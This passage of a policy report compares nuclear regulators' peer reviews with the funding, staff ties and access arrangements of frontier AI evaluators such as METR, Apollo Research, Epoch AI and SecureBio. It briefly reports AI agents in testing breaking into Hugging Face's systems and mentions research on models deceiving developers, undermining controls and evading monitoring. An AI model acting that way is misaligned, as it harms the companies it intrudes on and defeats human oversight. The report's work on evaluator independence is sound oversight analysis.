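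The reviewers are also colleagues of the people they review. A commissioner of the French regulator led the 2022 mission to Finland (World Nuclear News), and Finnish regulators sit on teams that visit other countries. SÚJB's staff had reviewed foreign regulators before SÚJB's own review in 2013. Its head at the time chaired the IAEA's Commission on Safety Standards, which oversees the standards the reviewers were applying. A reviewer might reasonably expect to meet her hosts again, perhaps when they review her own agency.

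The IAEA excludes people from the host country from its review teams and considers conflicts of interest when choosing members. The main text of its guidelines doesn't define which ties would disqualify a reviewer, though the agency also has internal clearance procedures. For follow-up missions, it prefers people who took part in the first one. These reviewers know what their recommendations meant, but they may also want to find that their advice worked.

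IRRS reviewers are mostly public officials, and they have much less to gain from a licensee than a TSO with a consulting contract does. The 2013 team criticised SÚJB's handling of conflicts even though SÚJB's head held a position at the IAEA. Regulators may also be more open about problems with collegial reviewers than with an inspector, because the reviewers can't punish them.

A more likely source of bias is that the reviewers share the regulator's assumptions. Most of them come from countries where specialists move between industry, research and regulation, so they may regard an adviser with industry ties as a normal inconvenience. They also come to learn, and the British inspector on the 2023 team told ONR that the mission had let him collect ideas to discuss at home. Exchanging ideas is one of the IAEA's official aims for the missions. It probably improves regulation in both countries,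 but it doesn't encourage anyone to question practices they all share.

The published standards limit how lenient reviewers can be. Because every recommendation cites a specific passage of the standards, an outsider can compare the facts in the report with that passage and see whether the conclusion follows. In the Czech case, a reader can see that the 2013 team cited the duty to look for advisers abroad but didn't ask SÚJB to do so. This check works only if the reviewers recorded the awkward facts.

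### What happens if the host does nothing

The IAEA says the decision to act on the findings "lies entirely with" the national authorities. A follow-up mission adds some pressure, since the regulator has to explain any recommendation that is still open, but the host has to request that mission too. Some governments commit more firmly. Slovakia's formally approved an action plan on the findings of its 2022 mission, according to the country's nuclear regulator, ÚJD SR.

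Findings can also help the regulator. The Czech government approves the number of posts at SÚJB every year, and a recommendation from 18 countries' regulators is a better argument for more posts than a complaint from SÚJB alone. This gives a regulator a good reason to be open about staff shortages. It has less reason to volunteer that it depends too heavily on a particular adviser, because fixing this may create more work for it.

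The European Commission has stronger powers than the IAEA because it can take a member state to court for failing to put a directive into national law. In January 2021 the Slovak regulator sent its government an opinion for a preliminary Commission inquiry into how Slovakia had adopted the nuclear safety directive. The opinion covered public participation and conflicts of interest affecting the nuclear sector (ÚJD SR (2022)). But such an inquiry tests whether national law contains the right provisions, not whether a particular expert's advice was sound.

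Finally, the host has some control over publication. For 90 days after the IAEA sends the final report, the host decides who else may see it. The IAEA then publishes it unless the host asks for it to stay restricted. Finland and Slovakia announced in 2022 that they planned to publish their reports (IAEA (2022)).

Publishing reports by default is sensible, because a country has to act to keep one private. The IAEA issues a press release at the end of each mission, so the main conclusions normally become public even if the report does not. But a short press release is unlikely to mention that a regulator's adviser belongs to a utility. And if countries with embarrassing reports are more likely to restrict them, the published reports will make the world's regulators look somewhat better than they are.

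## Who pays AI evaluators and what else they sell

No international body interviews AI evaluators about their funding, as an IRRS team can interview a nuclear regulator's advisers. Outsiders therefore have to work out who pays the evaluators from what developers, evaluators and donors choose to publish.

### A map of 519 evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), is probably the broadest attempt so far to identify who funds AI evaluators. It covers 75 public system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, and traces each evaluation cited there to the organisation behind it and then to that organisation's funders.

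A mapping of 519 AI evaluations found that developers had done 68% themselves, which leaves about 166 by outside evaluators, or roughly two per system card. The same few outside evaluators kept appearing in different developers' cards, and some had received money from developers they helped to evaluate.

The researchers also tested whether the money came from unusually few sources. They compared the concentration of funding with what chance alone would produce, because in such a small field some evaluators would share a donor even if donors picked them at random. Funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce, and a small group of charities, companies and governments supplied much of it. Two evaluators that reach the same conclusion about a model may therefore depend on the same donor, although the test can't show whether this affected either conclusion.

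The map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. Developers' payments to evaluators under confidential contracts won't appear, so the study probably undercounts such ties. Developers also write the system cards and decide which evaluations to cite, and they have little reason to cite a critical test they never agreed to.

Outside evaluation is more common on subjects that researchers can study without a developer's help. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, another ICML study, compared 186 developers' release reports with 248 outside sources on topics such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on environmental impact was declining.

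### Donations and free tokens

METR relies mainly on donations and says it takes no money from AI companies. Its donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

METR refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In an older fundraising appeal, it was open to gifts from such employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. Many of these employees own shares in their company, so METR could then have received a large part of its budget from people with a financial interest in its findings.

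METR is funded by donations, so no developer can punish it by cancelling a fee. It can also currently afford to be selective. CNBC (2026) reported that METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

METR still depends on developers for non-monetary support. Developers charge for use of their models by the token, a small unit of text, but they give METR what it calls "significant free tokens". METR uses these for general research and engineering as well as evaluations, so the support continues between assessments.

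Suppose an evaluator spends $20 million a year and also uses free tokens that would cost $5 million. If the developers withdrew the tokens, the evaluator would have to raise another $5 million or do less work. A donor could make up that amount, but early access to an unreleased model is harder to replace because only its developer can provide it.

METR can avoid this problem by testing some models after release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as having had no company involvement. These models were easy to test this way because their developer had published them for anyone to download. But a test after release comes too late to influence the decision to release.

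Donations can be unreliable as well. Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million, according to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The drop may look worse than it was, because American nonprofits often record the whole of a multi-year grant in the year it is promised. Still, an evaluator that has to rely on its savings may find it hard to refuse a developer's contract.

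### Donors who own AI shares

Some of the donors have invested in the companies being evaluated. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He also provides much of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported METR. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in the same round. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large grantmaker.

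Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that putting a charity between an investor and an evaluator doesn't make the evaluator independent. He asks how people would feel if charities belonging to investors in BP and Shell funded the groups that assessed those companies. The test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR applies this test to the staff working on an assessment, and Bak-Coleman wants to apply it to donors too.

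He expects the reply that some of these donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. A donor who has done this no longer profits personally, but the charity has more to give away when the AI company does well, so an evaluator hoping for another grant would still benefit, very indirectly, from the company's success.

This tie is much weaker than a fee. A donor who funds a whole organisation may not know which company it will assess next, and probably learns about a finding when everyone else does. Bak-Coleman traces the links between donors, companies and evaluators but doesn't identify a finding that those links changed. His argument is mainly about whether the public can be expected to trust these evaluators.

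The direction of the bias is also unclear. Someone who owns shares in Anthropic might prefer a gentle report on Anthropic and a harsh one on OpenAI. But many of these donors give because they fear an AI catastrophe, so an evaluator may feel more pressure to find danger than to overlook it. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked evaluators, including individuals at METR, both for their closeness to the companies and for their ties to effective altruism, a movement in which such fears are common.

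Evaluators could partly address the problem by asking large donors to declare their AI holdings. METR's website names many of its donors but doesn't list their holdings.

### Covering costs

When SecureBio charges for a test, it charges only enough to cover its costs, so it has less reason to seek paid work than a firm that profits from every test. But those costs include salaries. If a company stopped paying, SecureBio would have to find other work for its biologists or let some of them go.

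The size of this problem depends on how much of SecureBio's income comes from any one company. SecureBio discloses in its reports whether a developer paid for a test, but readers can't tell from this whether that developer provides 2% or 40% of SecureBio's budget. An annual list of its largest payers would be more useful.

SecureBio is paid for some of its tests and not others, so researchers could eventually look for evidence of bias by comparing the two groups of reports, as Short and colleagues did with factory audits that had different payers. They would need many more reports than SecureBio has published, and they would have to account for the possibility that SecureBio charges richer companies, whose models may differ in other ways.

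### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, takes donations and does paid work for AI developers. In November 2024 it introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI models) of very difficult maths problems that more than 60 mathematicians contributed to. The problems were new and unpublished, so models couldn't have learned the answers from the internet. The best models solved fewer than 2% of them.

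On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the benchmark's problems. The same day, Epoch AI updated its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for its support, which earlier versions hadn't mentioned. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI wrote on the forum LessWrong that many contributors hadn't known about OpenAI's funding.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's founders, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's involvement until around the time of the o3 announcement, and he said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. He also confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on them.

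Epoch AI later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. It said it would withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI so that it could check the company's results independently. In April 2025 it tested the released version of o3 and published a score of about 10%, which was awkward for its customer. The score didn't show that OpenAI had cheated, because the released model was different from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and the two tests used different amounts of computing power and different sets of problems.

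No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. The payment mattered more because OpenAI also owned the questions, held most of the answers and could keep its role secret. Readers who saw o3's score in December had good reason to think that the test was independent of OpenAI. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had even more reason to object, because some of them might have refused to write for OpenAI.

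Epoch AI now lists its donors and customers on its *Funders* page. The page shows that OpenAI paid for more work on FrontierMath in 2026, including an audit of its data, and that Google DeepMind and xAI have also been customers. Epoch AI promises to disclose all research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, which it failed to do in 2024. It also looks for partners who will give it full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

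The list may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000, and it omits how much each customer paid. Epoch AI tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants and uses any profit mainly to subsidise its public research, so developers' fees help to fund that research as well as the work they commission.

Epoch AI receives enough in donations that it could probably survive without OpenAI's money. However, it gives amounts for roughly $50 million of those donations, and about $48 million of that came from Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI also invests some of its savings in AI and semiconductor shares, arguing that it will then have more money if AI advances quickly, which is when its work would matter most. This may be sensible financial planning, but it gives an organisation that measures AI progress a small stake in the companies behind that progress.

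### Evaluators with something else to sell

Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their developers or evade human control. It began as a nonprofit in 2023, when it told potential supporters that it would hire more people once it had closed its funding gap. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it wrote that evaluators "should be fairly compensated for their work". An evaluator that can charge the full cost of a test doesn't have to skimp on the work, as many of the underpaid auditors in Gujarat presumably did.

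In January 2026, Apollo Research announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It expected demand for its work to grow faster than a nonprofit could handle. Investors led by the venture capital firm 50Y funded a new product business, while donors continued to support Apollo's governance and some of its research. This makes Apollo less dependent on grants, but its investors will expect it to make sales.

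Apollo's main product is Watcher, a tool that monitors AI coding agents, which creates an unusual conflict of interest when Apollo evaluates another company's monitoring system. In September 2026 Apollo looked for weaknesses in a monitoring system for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and then worked with OpenAI to fix them, according to Apollo Research's *From Research to Product*. Apollo might gain if OpenAI's system looked poor, because it sells monitoring tools, but it might also prefer to be polite because it wants to work with OpenAI again. These interests don't necessarily cancel out, since Apollo could exaggerate the general need for monitoring while going easy on OpenAI.

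Apollo may also end up reviewing its own advice. In November 2026 it announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. One of their questions is whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to undermine its controls (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). If Apollo examines a monitoring system it helped to repair, the examiners should not be the people who worked on the repair. The IAEA's rule that experts may not review their own work would require the same of a nuclear TSO.

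Apollo reserves one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put Apollo's mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has criticised developers' power over evaluators. He would presumably notice if sales began to influence the evaluations, but the other two directors could outvote him. Apollo plans to add a second mission director when the board grows to six.

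Supporters of this model say that safety and profit sometimes go together. The essay *The case for AGI safety products* argues that automated safety research will need a lot of money, which for-profit companies can usually raise more easily. This is a good argument for companies that build safety tools, but it is weaker for evaluators. A customer can see whether a monitoring tool catches a misbehaving agent but can't easily see whether an evaluator left something out of a report.

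Irregular, a company that tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, has worked for OpenAI and Anthropic. Because it has commercial contracts, it doesn't need to please charitable donors. But only a few developers have models powerful enough to need its most advanced tests, and it could lose a large part of its business if one of them left. Irregular had also raised $80 million from investors by September 2025. Sequoia Capital, one of the leading investors, owns shares in OpenAI.

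### Investors and takeovers

Venture capital can let an evaluator turn down bad contracts for a while. Vals AI, a for-profit company, builds benchmarks that measure how well models perform industry-specific tasks. It grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC.

An evaluator's remaining dependence varies with its customers. A bank choosing a model wants accurate results, much like the investors who once paid for bond ratings, while a developer that wants to advertise its model would like a high score. The evaluator's own investors may not care which of them buys the service, as long as sales grow quickly.

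An evaluator's owners may also sell it to one of the companies it assesses. In November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, as one of four organisations for its first embedded assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire's shareholders now know that OpenAI might make another offer. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in Goodfire in 2025.

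Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's job looks a lot like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Such work is legitimate and may well make the models safer. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes all four organisations as independent evaluators, so a reader could easily assume they do the same job.

### Scale AI and Meta

Scale AI is an example of an evaluator in which a developer bought a large stake. Scale began in 2016 and became one of the main suppliers of labelled data, the examples and human judgements that developers use to train models. Its customers included OpenAI, Google and Meta.

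In May 2024 Scale began publishing the SEAL leaderboards, which ranked its customers' models on skills such as coding and maths. It kept the test questions private so that developers couldn't train their models on them, but this also made it harder for outsiders to check the rankings for favouritism. Scale had another interest in the results because it sold data that could improve the skills it was measuring.

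In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, left to lead Meta's new AI laboratory but stayed on Scale's board. Meta's stake had no voting rights, and Scale said it would remain independent.

Scale's customers still worried, mainly that Meta might learn about their research from the data they ordered. Google, reportedly the largest customer, had planned to pay Scale about $200 million that year but began looking for other suppliers, and OpenAI wound down its work with the company. In July Scale cut about 200 jobs, or 14% of its staff.

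Scale continued to publish leaderboards after the deal, and there is no public evidence that it changed a ranking to help Meta. But anyone who used those leaderboards to compare Meta's models with Google's was relying on a company that was losing Google's business and in which Meta owned nearly half the shares. Meta's shares carried no voting rights, but this did little to reduce the conflict of interest, because Scale's managers still knew that Meta was their largest shareholder.

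Disclosure would have largely solved the problem with FrontierMath, because the mathematicians could have decided whether to take part and readers could have treated the score with caution. It did much less to solve the problem with Scale, whose deal with Meta was reported worldwide. A better safeguard would be a rule, agreed in advance, that an evaluator must hand its rankings to another organisation if a developer buys a large stake in it.

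### Paying into a pool

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded assessment because it considers the work urgent, but says that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources", CNBC reported.

The most detailed proposal for a pool is the AI Assessment Fund that Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie described in Tech Policy Press in 2025. Each large developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated that this would come to between $10 million and $50 million per company:

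0.05% × $19 billion = $9.5 million

0.05% × $100 billion = $50 million

Five companies in that range would contribute between about $50 million and $250 million a year. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period. The proposal also includes penalties for companies that retaliate against an assessor.

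Capital spending is an awkward basis for the levy because some developers rent much of their computing from cloud companies instead of building their own data centres. These developers could pay very little unless the fund also counted their rent.

A larger weakness is that no law would require companies to contribute, so a company could stop paying. If five companies contributed equally, each would provide 20% of the money, and the fund's managers might hesitate to offend even one of them. The Finnish levy for nuclear research avoids this problem because licensees have to pay it. A pool also gives a single company less influence over its assessor, but all five companies might prefer quick tests and lenient standards.

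Competition law is another difficulty, since rivals that agree which assessors to pay are also deciding which ones not to pay. This is one reason Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund. They point to the AI Safety Fund, a smaller research fund supported by developers and initially managed by the Meridian Institute.

### Public money

Governments already pay for some evaluation. The British government's AI Security Institute helps fund METR, and the European AI Office buys technical help. But public budgets don't always cover the work that public authorities need. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, describes a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for a six-month project to evaluate AI manipulation for the European AI Office. Private donors were therefore helping to pay for evidence for the Office's new enforcement powers.

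*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a paper from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, distinguishes between evaluations developed by a government itself, by a government with contractors, by outside organisations with grants, and by AI companies. It proposes nine criteria for choosing who should develop an evaluation. A grant probably gives the evaluator more freedom than a contract, because the government doesn't specify every test, but it also gives the government less assurance of getting the evidence it needs.

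Companies can also offer grants. Anthropic has set up a $5 million programme for outside researchers who build evaluations of how AI affects users' wellbeing. The researchers work independently and publish the results for any developer to use. Anthropic still chooses who gets the money, free access to its models and technical support, so the grants have some of the same weaknesses as a contract.

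Publicly funded evaluators depend on a government instead of developers, and that government may want its country's companies to succeed or may lose interest after an election. Public funding also has to cover high salaries. METR says it competes directly with AI companies for staff, and few government agencies could match what those companies pay.

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes an evaluator who wanted to test whether models could exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. He would have had to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with foreign governments. One developer suggested that its model could search the internet for new flaws instead. A public body would be better able to pay, but it would have to decide whether to spend taxpayers' money in a market for hacking tools.

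### Who would choose the assessor

Pooled or public money does little if the developer can still pick the assessor. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, wants governments to license independent verification organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who rely on large developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". But licensing might not change who pays the evaluators or who chooses them, and official certification didn't stop the auditors in Gujarat from inventing readings.

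Curi reported that Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models. Rivals have the necessary expertise and could pay for the work themselves. But they could also benefit from making each other's models look dangerous, or from agreeing to review each other leniently. Few companies would want a competitor to inspect an unreleased model.

An independent body that assigned evaluators would need technical staff to judge, for example, whether a team that is good at testing chatbots can also test an agent that writes and runs its own software. Experts borrowed from developers would still have ties to those companies, while staff without that experience might assign the wrong team. For some biological or cyber tests, there may be only two or three qualified teams, which would limit how random the assignment could be.

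A new fund could start with repeat checks like those in Gujarat, paying a second team to redo a random fifth of the tests that developers commission. This would cost much less than replacing the existing contracts. The developer would still have to let the second team test the same version of the model.

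## Staff ties, shareholdings and moves between organisations

Pooled funding could make an evaluator less financially dependent on a developer, but it wouldn't change its staff's shareholdings or personal relationships. Suppose a researcher leaves a developer to join a nonprofit evaluator and keeps $2 million of shares in the developer. Her partner and several of her friends work there. Even if the evaluator refuses the developer's money, she would lose $200,000 if an unfavourable report reduced the developer's value by 10%.

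Her other ties would remain even if she sold the shares. She may feel loyal to her old team or hold a grudge against it, and she may be slow to find fault with methods she helped to design. A critical finding could make her partner's job harder. If she hopes to return to the developer, she has a reason to seem agreeable to the managers who would hire her.

Familiarity develops slowly. After months in the same office, a reviewer might accept an explanation from an engineer she likes where she would ask a stranger for the records.

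Three American professions have had to deal with these ties for decades. Resident inspectors work for the nuclear regulator, the NRC, but have their offices at nuclear plants. Bank examiners work for the agencies that supervise banks, and financial auditors work for private firms that their clients pay.

| Tie | Resident inspectors | Bank examiners | Auditors of public companies |
|---|---|---|---|
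| Shares | None in nuclear companies on an NRC list | Generally none in banks, under each agency's rules | None in the client |
| Former employer | Normally no work on its affairs for a year | Normally no work on its affairs for a year | No audit of a period when they worked there |
| Long presence | Traditionally at most seven years at one plant | Agencies rotate lead examiners, often after about five years | Lead partner changes after five years |
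| Next job | May join the plant's owner, with limits on contact with the government | Senior examiners wait a year before joining the bank | Firm may lose the client if a member of the audit team takes a top finance job there |

### Disclosure

The other safeguards depend on disclosure, because a manager can't reassign someone over a shareholding she doesn't know about. The main drawback for staff is some loss of privacy.

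*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research organisation GovAI, describes the American disclosure rule for financial auditors. Before accepting a client, and every year afterwards, an audit firm must give a written account of any relationship that could reasonably affect its independence, discuss the possible effects and confirm that it is independent.

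The account goes to the client's audit committee, a group of board members who can hire another firm. Readers of an AI evaluation usually learn about a tie from the finished report, when they can only trust the findings less.

In its public summary, METR says it mitigates conflicts of interest where possible and discloses the rest in its reports. SecureBio puts more emphasis on disclosure in its own summary, promising to disclose its funding and potential conflicts relevant to an assessment. Both organisations leave the details to separate conflict-of-interest policies.

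Personal relationships are hard to disclose in useful detail. METR has reported that some people involved in an evaluation were close to employees of AI companies. To judge how much such a tie matters, a reader would need to know whether the friend or partner worked on the model under test and whether the person with the tie wrote the evaluation's conclusions. In a field this small, publishing both facts could identify the people involved. The evaluating organisation could instead show the details to an outside reviewer and publish the reviewer's opinion.

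### Recusal

Recusal means keeping a person with a tie away from the affected assessment. It suits ties that can't reasonably be given up, such as a marriage, and still lets the person work on assessments of other companies.

American federal employees, including NRC inspectors, face criminal penalties if they take part in a matter that would affect their own financial interests. The rule also covers the interests of a spouse, a minor child and any organisation with which the employee is negotiating for a job. An inspector who starts discussing a job with a plant's owner must stop working on that plant, even before either side makes an offer.

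Under a separate ethics rule, a federal employee should normally stay out of a specific matter involving a company she worked for in the past year if a reasonable person would question her impartiality. Her agency can still authorise her to take part if it needs her enough. METR's test similarly depends on the view of a reasonable outsider.

Apollo Research recuses any individual "considered to have a financial interest" in a company from evaluating that company. Someone at Apollo has to decide what counts as a financial interest, and the published wording doesn't mention friendships or past employment. A researcher who used to work at a company and sold her shares in it last week could apparently evaluate her former team, though other internal rules might prevent this.

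Recusal is hard for a small organisation to manage. If only two people on a team understand how a developer monitors its AI agents and one of them is married to an employee of the developer, the other has to do the work without a qualified colleague to check it. The recused expert may also influence the result informally, for example if her colleague asks her a question over lunch. An evaluator could reduce this risk by keeping her out of the project's files and meetings.

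### Selling the shares

Selling shares removes the financial interest. The NRC bars many of its employees from owning securities in companies on a list that includes reactor operators and suppliers. The ban also covers their spouses and minor children, since employees could otherwise transfer the shares to them.

The rules for financial auditors go further in one respect. They ban direct investments in the client by other partners in the lead partner's office, as well as by everyone on the audit team. Those partners may never see the client's accounts, but they could put pressure on a colleague who does.

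Shares in a listed utility are easy to sell within a day. An AI researcher with shares in the private developer she is assessing may have to wait for the company to organise a sale or approve a buyer, so it could decide when she gets her money. Tax on the gain is another obstacle to selling. American government employees who must sell an investment can get a certificate that postpones this tax if they reinvest the money in permitted assets, but employees of private evaluators cannot.

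A staff member who owns shares in a company could promise to give them to charity, but an informal promise is easy to change. A legally binding transfer would be better but, as with donors who own AI shares, it wouldn't remove every interest in the company's success.

METR doesn't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, so an employee with valuable shares can't become an important donor to the organisation that assesses her employer. As worded, the policy doesn't cover former employees who still own shares, though their financial interest in the company may be just as large.

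### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period can require staff to wait before assessing a former employer, which gives old loyalties and grudges some time to fade. It can also require them to wait before joining a company they have assessed, which makes the prospect of a job there less immediate.

Congress passed the rule for bank examiners, 12 U.S.C. § 1820(k), in 2004. That year, Senate investigators reported that Riggs Bank in Washington had helped Augusto Pinochet, the former Chilean dictator, hide money. The lead federal examiner at Riggs had retired in 2002 and taken a senior job at the bank.

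For a year after leaving government, a senior examiner may not accept pay from a bank or its parent company as an employee, officer, director or consultant if she had continuing responsibility for that bank for at least two of her last twelve months in government. If she does, the authorities can remove her from the job, ban her from the industry for up to five years and fine her. The head of her agency can waive the restriction after certifying that doing so wouldn't harm the integrity of supervision.

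Financial auditors have a different rule, which penalises the firm. Under 15 U.S.C. § 78j-1, a firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officers worked for the firm and took part in that company's audit during the year before the current audit began. A company that wants to hire someone who recently worked on its audit as finance chief must wait or find another audit firm. This gives both employers a reason to prevent the move, whereas the rule for bank examiners relies mostly on the individual.

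An NRC inspector can go to work for a plant's owner without a general waiting period. Federal law does permanently bar her from representing the company before the government on specific matters in which she was personally and substantially involved. This protects the NRC from a former colleague's influence but does less to stop an inspector from being lenient because she wants a job with the owner.

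For AI, Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could have to wait before joining a developer they assessed or one of its competitors. They also list cooling-off periods as a way to protect a developer's intellectual property, since an evaluator who has seen its training methods could be valuable to a rival.

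A ban that includes competitors would cover most of the companies that need an AI evaluator's most specialised skills, whereas a bank examiner who can't join one bank still has hundreds of others. Charnock and colleagues accept that such restrictions could make it harder to recruit evaluators. An evaluation organisation could pay departing staff to wait before joining a developer. If four left for developers each year and it paid each of them $300,000, it would spend $1.2 million a year on people who were not working.

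Contracts may not be enough to make an evaluator's staff wait before joining a developer. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California, where courts won't enforce most agreements that stop people from taking another job. A rule like the one for auditors might be more practical. An evaluator could publicly commit not to assess a developer for a year after that developer hires the person who led its last assessment. The developer could still hire that person, but it couldn't use that evaluator for its next model.

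Even with an enforceable waiting period, an examiner who expects a job offer once it ends has some reason to please the prospective employer now.

### Rotation

Rotation limits how long one person can assess the same organisation. Resident inspectors need such a limit because they work at the plant every day, checking equipment, watching operators and following repairs, and may live in a town where the plant is the main employer. The NRC posts at least two to each plant and has traditionally moved them on after seven years at most. If two inspectors start three and a half years apart, the plant regularly gets a new inspector while the other inspector still knows its history.

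The limit for financial auditors is shorter. The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must leave the audit after five consecutive years, and under the regulator's detailed rules they can't return for another five. The accounting firm can stay, so a new partner may still hesitate to admit that her predecessor, who is also her colleague, missed something.

Short and colleagues found that factory auditors recorded slightly fewer violations when they returned to a factory, which modestly supports rotation. But this finding can't show how quickly familiarity builds up, or whether a resident inspector becomes lenient after two years or ten.

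AI evaluators have had little need to rotate staff so far. When METR first tested Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, it sent one person for three weeks. Charnock and colleagues now recommend that evaluators have a continuous presence inside developers, which would make familiarity between their staff a much bigger problem.

But frequent rotation would waste useful knowledge. Charnock and colleagues report METR's finding that some weaknesses at Anthropic would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone without technical knowledge of the company's systems. A replacement might need weeks to learn enough to find them, and the systems would keep changing in the meantime. Rotation also requires a second qualified person, whom a small evaluator may not have.

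If it doesn't, Charnock and colleagues suggest that staff who don't work at the developer periodically review the findings. Reviewers in another office are less likely to have befriended the developer's engineers. But they would need the underlying evidence, because a friendly evaluator may have left the most awkward observation out of the draft.

### How many people to exclude

The rules proposed for AI auditors are looser than those for financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar only an audit's leader from directly holding shares in the audited company and let the rest of the team keep theirs if they disclose them. A financial auditor has to sell any shares in the client before joining the audit team.

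The AI proposal would therefore let a junior specialist with a large shareholding write an important part of the analysis. The ban on direct holdings would also not cover a lead auditor's investment in Amazon or Google, which both own stakes in Anthropic. Those stakes are usually a small part of a much larger business, so the interest is weaker. Shares in a direct rival could matter more, because a harsh report might raise their value.

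Charnock and colleagues argue that excluding everyone with previous connections to a frontier developer would probably be impractical and undesirable. They think some assessments of whether models behave as intended would require expertise comparable to that of a developer's senior researchers, which few people could acquire without ever having worked for a developer. They prefer disclosing and managing conflicts in proportion to their seriousness.

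This is compatible with a ban on shares for lead auditors. Four people contributed to both papers. Former employees can sell their shares, but they can't change where they used to work. Suppose twelve people are qualified for an assessment. Eight of them used to work for the developer, and three of those eight still own shares in it. Excluding all former employees would leave four people. Barring only the shareholders from leading would leave nine possible leaders, and all twelve could still join the team.

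The shortage is a better reason to accept past employment than to accept current shares. If one of the three shareholders is essential, the evaluator could ask her to sell her shares before the work begins. If she can't sell in time, it could limit her to explaining technical details and have someone else interpret them. It could also publish its reasons for using her, as the NRC must when it waives its conflict-of-interest rules for a contractor.

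## Who controls access, scope and publication

An evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, even if it refuses the developer's money, has its staff sell their shares in the developer and recuses anyone married to one of the developer's engineers. The developer can grant or end that access, narrow the questions, delay the report or invite a different evaluator next time.

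These powers matter more because the same organisations work together repeatedly. Between March and early November 2026, METR published six assessments of Anthropic's models, risk reports or internal systems. If Anthropic stopped inviting it, METR would lose access to much of what it exists to study, although it would lose no fees.

An evaluator may also soften a report for unselfish reasons. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI let METR investigate what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) acknowledges that the work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this concern affected some decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. The investigators stand by their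 main claims. But softening a finding for this reason would mislead readers as much as softening it for money.

### AEF-1 and how SecureBio applies it

AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. It gives evaluators a common set of terms to ask for. SecureBio, a member that helped write the standard, has published an account of how it applies AEF-1 in five areas.

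The first is access and resources. SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the planned release, including its tools and safeguards. It also asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, to test what someone could do after bypassing the safeguards. A developer can refuse either request. If SecureBio thinks its access was too limited to assess something relevant, it says so in its public report. This puts some pressure on the developer, but it can't show what a better test would have found.

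SecureBio's conflict-of-interest rules cover payment and also bar developers from organisational or financial control over its research or assessments. It also promises to disclose other potential conflicts, which should surely include its wish to be invited back, though its summary doesn't mention this.

The clause on analytic autonomy protects the evaluator's choice of methods and its control over the analysis, interpretation and writing. This protection is less useful when the evaluator's access is limited. For example, SecureBio was free to choose its methods when it tested OpenAI's Astra, but it had only four days, which was too short to use all the methods it might have chosen.

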